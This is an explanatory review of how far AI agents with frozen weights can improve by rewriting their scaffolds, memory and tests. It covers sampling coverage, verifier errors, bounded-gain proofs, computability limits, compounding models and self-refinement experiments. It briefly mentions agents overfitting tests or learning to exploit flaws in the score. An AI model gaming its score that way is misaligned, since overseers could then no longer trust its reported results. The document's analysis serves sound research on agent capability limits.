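# Limits on capability gains from self-improvement when a model's weights are frozen

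## What stays fixed, what changes, and three meanings of a ceiling

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training. Developers usually leave the weights unchanged after training. When they do, the model is frozen, and it processes every request with the same weights. An AI agent is a model combined with ordinary software that lets it act. The software runs code the model writes, fetches files the model specifies, and returns the results to the model as text. An agent with frozen weights improves itself when it changes some of this software or the text given to the model, and performs better as a result.

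How far an agent can improve itself with frozen weights is an open question. The gains may level off at what the model could already do, or each gain may make the next one easier to find. In the second case, frozen weights would limit the agent much less than one might expect.

### What an agent can change

The base model is the frozen language model inside the agent, regardless of how it was trained before its developer froze it. The scaffold is everything around the model: the prompts, tools, memory, tests, and the control code that determines when to call the model and how to use its output. Many papers call this the "harness". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. It adds a temporary state X, the working memory for the current task, which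 the agent usually discards when the task ends.

A frozen model can still behave differently over time, because its output also depends on the text it reads. An agent can change that text. It can also change how it handles the model's output, such as by running it, testing it, or discarding it and asking again.

The smallest such change is to the current answer. An agent drafts a cover letter, rereads it, sees that it has named the wrong company, and writes a second draft. Nothing outlasts the task, so Ren and colleagues do not count this as self-improvement, which they reserve for durable changes. Notes and skills last beyond the task. An agent that books travel finds that one airline's website rejects accented names, writes this in a file, and reads the file before the next booking. *DIVE* (2026) is a research system of this kind. One frozen model attempts tasks, reads feedback and rewrites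 its own written skills, with no stronger model to teach it. Its scores rose on held-out tasks, which played no part in the improvement process.

An agent can also rewrite the scaffold's code. For example, if a coding agent's fixes keep breaking other parts of the program, it can edit its own control code to run all the tests before submitting anything. Memory is strictly speaking part of the scaffold too, but adding a note doesn't change the control code, and the two kinds of change have separate literatures.

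The last thing an agent can change is a population of programs. For example, to produce a script that packs boxes into a van, the model writes thirty versions, a scoring program measures the wasted space in each, and the model uses the best few to write thirty more. This method is called evolutionary code search, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is based on it. It improves the packing script, but the agent that writes the script may stay the same unless the programs in the population are themselves scaffolds.

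The hope that such loops might compound is much older than language models. I. J. Good (1966, often dated 1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described mathematically a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It must therefore reject even good rewrites if it cannot prove they are useful. From 2023, researchers used language models to propose changes, and test results largely replaced proofs. Reflexion (2023) turned the errors of failed attempts into written reflections. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin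 (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, list STOP (2023), FunSearch (2024) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which rewrites its own scaffold, as systems that improve code while the model stays fixed. Changing the weights is still less common. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), whose agent edits its own weights, describes earlier self-improving systems as mostly rewriting their prompts, answers or code.

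### Three meanings of "the base model's level"

A base model's "level" can mean at least three things, so the claim that a frozen-weight agent "saturates at the level of its base model" can be true in one sense and false in another.

The simplest meaning of a ceiling is pass@1, the share of tasks the model solves with one attempt each. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured it for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from GitHub in which a solution counts if it passes the repository's own tests. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each, and 56% at least once in 250 independent attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time, which used two stronger models, solved 43%. The agent kept no notes and rewrote no code between attempts. So if "the base model's level" means pass@1, the claim is false, because an agent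 can exceed that level without learning anything.

The 56% is an instance of the second level, the sampling ceiling, which is the score parallel sampling reaches at a stated budget when a perfect verifier picks the answer. Parallel sampling means making independent attempts and selecting one. A verifier is whatever scores or accepts a candidate answer, such as a test suite, a scoring program, the environment or another model. The definition has to include the budget because, as Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability above zero would eventually solve everything. With unlimited attempts, the ceiling is therefore 100% for nearly any model, which is uninformative. At affordable budgets, models differ a great deal. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, while all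 eight models of the Pythia family solved nothing with 10,000.

This ceiling also depends on the scaffold. Each of the 250 attempts was a whole session in which the model used one particular set of code-editing tools. Better tools might raise the chance of success on some issues from near zero to an appreciable level, and the agent could then exceed the ceiling measured with the old tools. Whether agents that rewrite their own scaffolds achieve this has to be tested experimentally.

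The third level is the scaffold ceiling, the best result any scaffold could get from a given frozen model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare the agent to a craftsman whose workshop changes but whose hands stay the same. A sharper tool extends what the hands can do, but rearranging the benches doesn't make them more dexterous. They write the ceiling as V*(W), where W is the model's weights, and they assume that it exists but have not measured it.

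Read this way, the claim that the agent cannot get past the base model's level is true almost by definition, since an agent that changes only its scaffold cannot do better than the best possible scaffold, though it may stall far below that. The ceiling's value does not follow from the definition. For DeepSeek's model on SWE-bench Lite, the ceiling is at least 56% if the scaffold may run the repository's tests, because "make 250 attempts and keep one that passes" is itself a scaffold. Nobody knows how much higher it is. The definition also needs a restriction, because a person could write a scaffold with all the answers in a file, and every model would then score 100%. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore count only scaffolds that the model could construct itself.

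### Coverage, and why it needs a verifier

The share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k, or coverage. For a single task the arithmetic is short. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a task one time in fifty (p = 0.02), the chance that all of k = 100 attempts fail is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so coverage is about 87%. Another hundred attempts add only 11 points, bringing coverage to 98%, so plain sampling inherently has diminishing returns.

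This formula does not work with the average p of a whole benchmark. Suppose that half the tasks have p = 0.04 and the other half have p = 0. The average is still 0.02, but coverage at 100 attempts is only 49%, because more attempts don't help with the impossible half. Real benchmarks are closer to this than to the uniform case. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts would give 96% coverage if all problems were equally hard, but the rates measured for each problem give 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Brown and colleagues avoid this error by calculating coverage separately for each problem. They draw many attempts, count the correct ones, and compute how often a random sample of k attempts would include at least one correct one.

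The formula covers only independent attempts. In sequential refinement, each attempt takes account of the earlier ones, so p can rise along the way, or fall if the agent convinces itself that a bad approach is right.

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, but the agent still has to find that attempt. With p = 0.02, a hundred attempts contain two correct ones on average, and an agent that picks one at random succeeds 2% of the time. Voting helps only if the correct answer is also the most common one, which it often isn't on hard problems. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts at MATH problems from 100 to 10,000, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from voting or a trained scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

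A good but imperfect verifier also falls short. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt and wrongly accepts 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 attempts at the p = 0.02 task, it accepts all 200 correct ones and 490 of the 9,800 wrong ones. An agent that submits one of the accepted attempts at random is right 200 times in 690, or 29% of the time, even though coverage is nearly 100%. Making ten times as many attempts would multiply both groups by ten, so the agent would still be right 29% of the time. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this effect on short programming exercises. They ran solutions that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests against a much more thorough set, and the weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that turned out to be wrong. Even with infinitely many attempts, some models could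 not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

The quality of the verifier also matters when a model makes only a few attempts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of jobs done at a computer's command line. The models averaged 82.0% when the best attempt was selected using the tasks' own tests, and 72.3% when each model judged its own attempts. A single attempt averaged about 68%, so most of the gain from extra attempts depended on having the tests.

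### Telling saturation from compounding

Saturation means that the gains per round shrink toward zero. Compounding means that gains make later gains larger or easier to achieve. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the difference with a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. The reaction dies out if that number is below one and grows by itself if it is above one. The first man-made reactor, at 1.0006, doubled its output every two minutes. For an agent, suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points and every point gained makes half a point possible in the next round. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If every point instead makes 1.2 points possible, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and they keep growing until the score reaches the top of the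 scale.

Compounding is hard to measure on a scale with a maximum. The share of tasks solved cannot exceed 100%, so every curve flattens near the top, whether or not the agent's gains are compounding. A test of compounding needs tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement. It also needs to count cost, because an agent is compounding too if its gains stay the same size but each costs half as much as the one before.

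Measuring the gain per round on held-out tasks, with the same budget of attempts, money or feedback for each method, would separate the two. The p = 0.02 example shows why both conditions matter. If an agent made a hundred blind attempts at each task in every round and kept whatever passed, its score would rise from 87% to 98% to 99.8% without the agent learning anything. These scores would look like rapid self-improvement followed by saturation, but on new tasks with one attempt each the agent would still score 2%. Wang and colleagues find that earlier studies of agents that revise their scaffolds met neither condition. Those studies did not compare the method with plain sampling at an equal budget, and they took their feedback from the same benchmarks on which they reported final scores.

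Even a clear decline in gains is hard to interpret. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had two Claude models revise their own fixes to 55 SWE-bench Lite issues. Over three rounds of revision, the average gain in the share of tests passed fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for the stronger model, and from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 for the weaker one. Saturation could explain this pattern, but so could the experiment's design. The average included tasks already solved, which could gain nothing more, and the loop stopped work on a task as soon as it passed, so the remaining tasks were fewer and harder. The researchers also found that in real development work, the amount of code changed from commit to commit declined in sessions with AI help, and in much the same way among human programmers from before such tools existed. The decline may therefore be a general feature of editing code.

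They propose a better experiment but have not run it. It would keep the model fixed and give it a series of richer scaffolds: no tools, then the ability to run tests, then code search, then the ability to write new tools and keep them for later rounds. Every scaffold would be tested on the same tasks, and every round would run even after a success. The experiment would record the gain per round and pass@k for each scaffold. A rise in pass@k at the same k would suggest that the agent can now solve tasks it could not solve before, rather than only solving the same ones sooner.

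## What theory says about an upper limit

Nobody has measured the upper limit on what an agent can gain from changes to its scaffold, so the claim that frozen weights limit an agent rests largely on mathematical arguments. Most of the proofs are short and correct, but it is harder to tell whether their assumptions hold for real agents.

### Why gains shrink on a bounded scale

Suppose an agent improves something whose quality cannot exceed a maximum B, such as a program that passes at most 100% of its tests. Write q₀ for the starting quality, q_t for the quality after round t, and η_t = q_t − q_{t−1} for the gain in round t. When we add up the gains over T rounds, the intermediate scores cancel, which leaves

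η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T = q_T − q₀ ≤ B − q₀.

However many rounds an agent runs, its total gain can't exceed the gap between its starting score and the maximum score. If the agent always keeps its best version so far, no gain is negative, so over endless rounds the gains must shrink toward zero. For example, an agent that starts at 40% can gain at most 60 points, so at most 12 rounds can add 5 points or more, and at most 60 rounds can add a full point or more.

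This proof uses no facts about language models, so it applies equally to a student revising an essay for a mark out of 100 and to an agent whose weights change every round. It also doesn't show when gains must slow. Gains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points add up to only 31, so an agent with 60 points left could compound its gains for five rounds before the bound limited them. The agent also doesn't have to end up near B, and could stall at 45%.

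### The dichotomy and the frozen-weight corollary

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues extend this argument into what they call a dichotomy. If quality cannot exceed some fixed B, the gains shrink to zero. If every round adds at least some fixed amount c > 0, quality passes any proposed B after slightly more than (B − q₀)/c rounds, so no ceiling exists.

They link the two cases to the set of changes an agent can reach with its current model and scaffold. In their view, revision levels off while that set stays fixed, and can keep producing steady gains only if the set keeps growing. As an example of growth, they describe a coding agent that can't tell whether a fix has worked because a test sometimes fails at random. The agent writes a small script that isolates the problem and keeps it. In later rounds, it can use the script to check fixes it couldn't check before, even though the model hasn't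 changed.

The corollary about frozen weights assumes that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the reachable set while the weights W stay fixed, and that quality never exceeds V*(W), the scaffold ceiling, under any scaffold the model can construct. It follows that the agent levels off at or below V*(W), and that only a change to the model itself can raise this limit.

The corollary's second assumption is that such a ceiling exists, so the corollary is not evidence for one. The proof only substitutes V*(W) for B. On a scale that ends at 100%, some ceiling must exist, but it could be 100%, in which case the corollary adds nothing to the argument about bounded gains. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have not measured whether the first assumption holds either. They checked their algebra with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but Lean cannot check whether the assumptions describe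 real agents.

The other half of the dichotomy, unbounded growth, is possible only on a quality scale with no maximum. A plateau on a benchmark is poor evidence that the reachable set is fixed, because every curve flattens near 100%. Some measures, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second, have no obvious maximum. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect plateaus on these measures too, because an agent may overfit a fixed set of tests, run out of easy improvements, or learn to exploit flaws in the score. They give these reasons informally and have not proved that any of them forces a plateau.

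On an unbounded scale, shrinking gains do not imply a ceiling either. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink toward zero, yet their total eventually passes any number. The total grows very slowly, reaching about 7.5 after a thousand rounds and 14.4 after a million.

The choice of scale can decide whether the same progress looks like saturation or compounding. If an agent halves its failure rate every round, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% to 6.25%, its success rate rises by 25 points, then 12.5, then 6.25, which looks like saturation. But the average number of tasks per failure doubles every round, from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, which looks like compounding. Someone who needs a hundred bookings in a row without a mistake would care more about the number of tasks per failure.

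### Combining several agents

An agent can also run several workers, each with its own scaffold, and combine their answers. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that picking the best of k workers' answers reaches exactly the best worker's ceiling. They had conjectured that selection could do better, but they found a counterexample while trying to verify this in Lean. Consulting all the workers in every round can speed up progress, because each round then gains at least as much as the best worker is guaranteed to add. The total gain still cannot exceed B − q₀.

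This result is weaker than it sounds, because it defines a worker's ceiling as the highest quality the worker can reach on any task. Suppose one worker can solve only the first 50 of 100 tasks, and another can solve only the other 50. Each can answer some task perfectly, so each worker has a ceiling of 100%, as does the pair. But on all 100 tasks, each worker alone scores 50%, while the pair scores 100% if a perfect verifier chooses between their answers. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude from their theorem that one should upgrade the model before adding more agents, but this does not follow for scores averaged over many tasks.

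Without a verifier, the agent can let the workers vote. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues treat each worker as either right or wrong on each task, so a majority vote gets every task right only if fewer than half the workers fail on each one. If three workers each fail a different third of the tasks, two of the three are always right and the vote scores 100%. If they all fail the same third, the vote scores 67%, no better than one worker. Voting can also do worse than one worker. If each of three workers solves a different one of three tasks, an agent with a perfect verifier could solve all three, but a majority vote gets all three wrong.

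To see how much real failures overlap, the researchers reanalyzed their revision experiment on 55 SWE-bench Lite tasks. They counted each run as a worker, which gave 30 workers (two models, three kinds of feedback, and five runs of each combination). There was at least one task that all 30 workers failed, and at least half of them failed on 23 of the 55 tasks (42%). The average worker failed 35.6% of the tasks. If each worker had failed each task independently with that probability, at least half would have failed on only about four of the 55 tasks.

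The vote's 42% error rate is higher than the average worker's because the pool mixes a strong model with a weak one. Voting within each model's group would have gained almost nothing. Among the 15 workers using the stronger model, the vote would fail on 14.5% of tasks, against 14.7% for the average worker. For the weaker model, the figures are 54.5% and 56.5%. The 30 workers were much less varied than their number suggests, because they all used one company's models and the kind of feedback had no detectable effect on their results. It remains untested whether models from different companies fail on sufficiently different tasks for voting to help. An actual vote might do somewhat better than these counts imply if the wrong answers differ from one another, because the right answer could then be the most common one without having a majority.

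A weighted vote can do better than a simple majority, but only up to a point. Boosting, a standard method in machine learning, consults predictors one after another, gives more weight each time to the cases they still get wrong, and combines them in a weighted vote. Let ε₀ be the smallest share of tasks that any weighted vote of a fixed pool gets wrong, and suppose that each worker consulted is right on at least 1/2 + γ of the reweighted tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues show that if ε₀ is above zero, this can continue for at most

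T ≤ ln(1/ε₀) / (2γ²)

rounds. With ε₀ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, that is 115 rounds, regardless of how much money is available for more. The limit disappears only if some weighted vote of the pool already gets every task right. The researchers know of no coding agent that uses this procedure, so the formula describes a possible design and not current practice.

### What a self-revising program can compute

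Computability theory gives a limit that does not depend on any quality scale. It studies which problems a program can solve with unlimited time and memory. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that some problems are unsolvable even then. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that an agent cannot escape such limits by turning itself into a different program. The proof treats everything the agent can change, including its notes, its tests and the code that proposes revisions, as data in one file. A single fixed program can then read the file, carry out the next revision, save the result and repeat until an answer appears. This program produces the same answers as the self-revising agent, so the agent cannot solve any problem that no fixed program with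 the same resources can solve. The result holds however often the agent revises itself, even if it also revises its method of revision. It requires only that a computer can carry out each revision.

Lu writes A for the agent's declared resources, meaning every source of answers it may consult, and C(A) for the yes-or-no problems that a program with access to A can decide. The agent cannot get beyond C(A) by revising itself. The file it revises could also contain the model's weights and training code, so an agent that retrains itself faces the same limit. Computability theory therefore gives no reason to think that freezing the weights puts an agent at a disadvantage.

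The limit is also far too loose to constrain improvement in practice. C(A) includes every problem that a program could solve given unlimited time. A program that tries every possible divisor will factor any 1,000-digit number, but it may not finish within the lifetime of the universe. An agent that discovered a fast method would make an enormous practical gain without leaving C(A). Lu gives the example of an agent that answers more and more questions quickly by storing answers in an ever-growing table, and states that the theorem puts no numerical limit on practical improvement. Any benchmark with a finite number of tasks also lies inside C(A), because a table of the correct answers is itself a program, so the computability limit on a benchmark score is always 100%.

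Work on language models as universal computers shows how loose the limit is. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. A language model that reads only inputs of limited length cannot do this by itself, but *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that adding an external memory is enough to make it universal. Simple software takes a prompt from the memory and sends it to the model. It then stores the values in the model's reply, and one of those values determines the next prompt. With prompts that Schuurmans wrote and no change to its weights, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B imitated a tiny universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. There were few enough cases that Schuurmans could check the model's reply to each. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) gives a construction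 that doesn't need software to interpret the replies.

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026), Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans found a prompt with which a Llama 4 model correctly carried out all 1,857 rules of another universal system. They obtained the same result from untrained networks with random weights. They trained only an encoder and a decoder, which translate between the system's symbols and the network's. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but does not expand what it can compute. An untrained network of sufficient size would therefore have the same computability limit as the best trained model. Lu points out that these constructions need unlimited storage, unlimited running time and an exactly correct reply at every step, which no deployed agent has.

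These results are another reason to restrict the scaffold ceiling to scaffolds that the model can construct itself. Without that restriction, even a weak model could in principle run any program that a person wrote for it, as in Schuurmans's construction. What a model can construct depends on what it can discover in a reasonable time, which computability theory does not cover.

### Information from outside the agent

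Agents usually improve by running tests, reading documents or asking people, as well as by reasoning. Lu counts each of these outside sources as an added resource E, so the limit becomes what a program could compute from A and E together. Freezing the model therefore does not fix an agent's resources, because the agent may get new information from its environment at any time.

A finite set of facts does not enlarge C(A), because someone could have written those facts into the program beforehand. But an agent that lacks a fact may have no way to work it out. Lu proves that if two situations look identical to an agent but require different answers, no rule can get both right. For example, the travel-booking agent could not have deduced that the airline's website rejects accented names, but it learned this from one failed booking.

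Counting gives a minimum for how much outside information an agent needs. Suppose it must identify one of 2^r possible rules by asking yes-or-no questions. The answers to q questions can distinguish at most 2^q rules, so in the worst case the agent needs at least r answers, or 20 for about a million rules. Revising how it chooses questions, even after every answer, cannot lower this minimum. A better scaffold can still help the agent avoid questions whose answers it could have worked out from earlier ones.

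Limited evidence also makes it risky to choose freely among revisions. In standard learning theory, the number of examples a learner needs depends on its capacity, which is roughly the variety of patterns it could fit. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove that the theory's usual guarantee of learning still holds under self-modification only if the capacity of all the models the agent can reach by modifying itself stays bounded. Their example is a learner that fits curves to data and switches to a more complicated curve whenever this improves the fit. A complicated enough curve can pass through any ten points, even random ones, but is useless for predicting the eleventh.

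This is in tension with the dichotomy, in which steady gains require a reachable set that keeps growing. If the set's capacity grows without limit, the agent loses the guarantee that its gains will carry over to new tasks. Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose accepting a revision only if it raises the score on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data. But the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of data, so an agent without it may still do well on the tasks it actually meets.

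### How checking each step helps

None of these limits prevents an agent from going far beyond what its model does in a single attempt. The main reason to expect that it can comes from a simple calculation. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.1^10, so the agent needs about ten billion attempts on average. Even 10,000 attempts would have only a one-in-a-million chance of including a success, and anyone who measured coverage with that many would conclude that the model cannot do the task.

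Now suppose the agent can check each step and keep it once it is right. Each step takes ten tries on average, so the whole task takes about 100, and a budget of 200 is enough more than 99% of the time. In general, n steps that each succeed with probability p take an average of (1/p)^n tries without intermediate checks and n/p tries with them. The model is no better at any step, but because the scaffold keeps its correct work, it can solve a task that sampling complete attempts would almost never solve. The sampling ceiling for complete attempts can therefore lie far below the scaffold ceiling.

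A single nearly impossible step restores the limit. If nine steps each succeed with probability 0.1 and the tenth with probability one in a billion, the first nine take about 90 tries in total and the tenth takes about a billion. If the tenth step's probability is zero, no number of tries will succeed. The agent then has to change the step by finding a missing fact, using a better tool, or breaking the step into smaller ones that it can check separately.

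Missing intermediate scores have a similar effect. If the agent can check its work only after every second step, it has to get two steps right in a row, and the task takes about 500 tries. With a check after every five steps, it takes about 200,000, and with a check only at the end, it again takes ten billion. A single missing check merges two steps into one, which only raises the total from 100 tries to 180. Long stretches without any sign of progress do far more harm. A score with partial credit, such as the space a packing script wastes, is therefore much more useful than a test that shows only whether the final answer is perfect.

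Checks can also be wrong. Suppose each check accepts every correct step but also accepts 5% of incorrect ones. A step that passes is then correct only 69% of the time, and all ten accepted steps are correct about 2.4% of the time. If a reliable test at the end tells the agent when to start over, the task takes roughly 2,800 tries on average, which is far more than 100 but far fewer than ten billion. The calculation also assumes that the agent knows what the steps are and that a step which passes its check leads toward the goal. In real work, a change that improves the score may lead to a dead end, and the agent may have to undo steps it already accepted.

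### A simple model of compounding

Checking steps explains how an agent can beat single attempts, but it does not show that one gain makes the next one larger. That question needs a separate model, which generalises the earlier example of gains that halve every round. Let the first round of self-improvement gain g, and let every later gain be r times the one before. The total is S = g + rg + r²g + …, and since everything after the first term is r times the whole series, S = g + rS. For r below 1, this gives

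S = g / (1 − r).

If the first gain is 2 points and each later gain is r times the one before, the total is 4 points for r = 0.5 and 20 points for r = 0.9. The early gains differ much less. The first three are 2, 1 and 0.5 points for r = 0.5, and 2, 1.8 and 1.62 points for r = 0.9. After three rounds, the agent with r = 0.5 has made 88% of its total gain, and the agent with r = 0.9 only 27%. At r = 1 or above, the total has no limit.

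When r is close to 1, a small error in measuring it therefore changes the predicted total gain a lot. With the same first gain, r = 0.85 gives a total of 13 points, and r = 0.95 gives 40. Short experiments cannot distinguish between such values. In the revision experiments by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the weaker model's second gain was 0.37 times its first, and its third was 0.92 times its second. Extrapolating from the first ratio implies a total further gain of 0.02, while extrapolating from the second implies 0.36.

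Falling costs can make an agent with a limit look as if it has none. Suppose each round gains 0.9 times as much as the last and costs 0.8 times as much. The gain per dollar then rises by 12.5% every round, which counts as compounding if we measure progress by cost. Lower costs let the agent approach its limit sooner, but the total gain still cannot exceed ten times the first round's gain. The total cost cannot exceed five times the first round's cost.

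The value of r depends partly on whether a gain improves the process that produces the next one. A better packing script helps only as a starting point for the next version, whereas a better testing tool can help the agent find and check further improvements, including improvements to the tool itself. In that case, r might exceed 1 for a while. It cannot stay above 1 on a bounded scale, but the bounded-gain argument does not determine how many rounds this phase could last or how much the agent could gain during it.

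## Reflection and repeated self-revision

In the simplest self-improvement loop, an agent rereads its own answer and revises it. The agent stores no notes and doesn't change its control code, so the loop needs only extra calls to the frozen model. Each revision starts from the previous draft, so gains could build on one another. In most experiments, however, the gains stop after a round or two unless the model receives external feedback on its errors.

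### The loop, step by step

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known version. The model writes a draft, and the scaffold prompts the same model to criticize the draft and then to revise it using the criticism. The scaffold repeats these two steps for a set number of rounds, at most four in the paper's experiments, or until the model finds nothing left to fix. Each revision prompt includes all the earlier drafts and criticisms so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. In one example, the model criticizes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, noting that this is slow and that the formula N(N + 1)/2 gives the same sum. The revised program uses the formula.

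Generic criticism helps a model revise less than specific criticism does. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to express the opposite opinion, it scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism, and 0 when it revised without any criticism.

*Reflexion* (2023) added a signal from outside the model. An agent attempts a task, and the environment returns a score or reports success or failure. The model writes a short summary of what went wrong, and the scaffold adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. A Reflexion agent can therefore learn from the environment that an answer is wrong, whereas in Self-Refine the model has to detect this itself.

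### When a revision can help

Let a be the share of answers that are right before a revision. Suppose the revision fixes a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability s. Afterwards, the share of right answers is

a′ = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f.

A round of revision raises a model's accuracy, a, only if (1 − a) × f is larger than a × s, where f is the fraction of wrong answers it fixes and s is the fraction of right answers it spoils. Suppose f = 0.2 and s = 0.05. A model that starts at 60% rises to 65%, then 69%, then 72%. A model that starts at 90% falls to 87.5%, because it has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. With enough rounds, both approach f/(f + s), which is 80%. Gains on any bounded scale must eventually shrink, but these stop 20 points below the maximum. Real loops may stall sooner, because the wrong answers that survive several rounds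 tend to be the ones the model cannot fix.

To make f large compared with s, the agent needs a way to tell wrong answers from right ones. The model can provide this if it judges answers better than it produces them. For example, a model may struggle to find two factors of 8,051, but once a draft contains 83 and 97, the model can check them by multiplying. If the model judges answers no better than it produces them, the agent needs outside information, such as an error message.

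Models have some ability to judge answers, but they are often worst at judging their own. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check hard mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 also missed Gemini's errors most often, so those errors may have been harder to spot, and the result does not prove that Gemini favours its own work.

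*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models accept their own wrong answers more often than those of other models. Six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written each one. The analysis adjusted for judges that accept too many answers in general and for errors that fool every judge. After these adjustments, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had written the answer itself. A model that accepts 20% of other models' errors would therefore accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

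How much better models are at judging answers than producing them also varies with the material. *The Future of Facts* (2026) used invented facts to control what models had seen, and found that the models verified facts better than they generated them only within a certain range of exposure to the data.

### The first results and the objection to them

Self-Refine greatly improved results on some of the seven tasks Madaan and colleagues tested, but hardly at all on others. When GPT-4 revised its conversational replies, the revised reply won 74.6% of comparisons with the original. On school mathematics, GPT-4 rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on mathematical solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so it rarely had anything to revise. When an outside source told the models whether the answer was wrong, the gains in mathematics exceeded 5 points.

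Even where revision helped, its returns diminished. On one task, the models had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given words. Their average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three rounds, gains of 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0 points. If the gains kept halving, the score would level off near 53.

Reflexion raised scores by 22 percentage points on a set of decision-making tasks over 12 rounds, by 20 points on questions that require combining several facts, and by up to 11 points on short programming exercises. The two papers suggested that models could correct themselves.

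*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the evidence for self-correction depended on the answer key. In several experiments, including Reflexion's on question answering, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision with and without the answer key. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics (GSM8K) and everyday reasoning (CommonSenseQA).

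| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, answer key stops the loop | Revised twice, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Without the answer key, every score fell. The gains with the key may not have come from reflection either. CommonSenseQA offers five answers per question, so after a wrong first answer, two different random guesses among the other four would include the right one half the time. Random guessing would have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached by revising with the key.

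Huang and colleagues also traced some of Self-Refine's gains to poor first prompts. In a task that involved using given words in a sentence, the prompt asking for criticism contained fuller instructions than the first prompt. When they put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also argues that a loop that calls the model nine times should be compared with nine independent attempts. On GSM8K, debate, a form of revision in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a simple vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. The same comparison is relevant to longer agent tasks, such as those in Terminal-Bench.

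### What newer models do

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, and much of that reasoning consists of checking and backtracking. Such models might also be good at revising finished answers. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 grades it as meeting all of them. Each model gave a first answer and could then revise it up to four times.

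Without guidance, the models hardly improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best final score, rose only from 29.5% to 31.3%. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%, and GPT-4.1 fell from 23.4% to 21.8%. Across all the models, the change ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6. A ceiling effect cannot explain this, since even the best model still failed more than two thirds of the problems. On average, the models stopped revising around the third or fourth turn.

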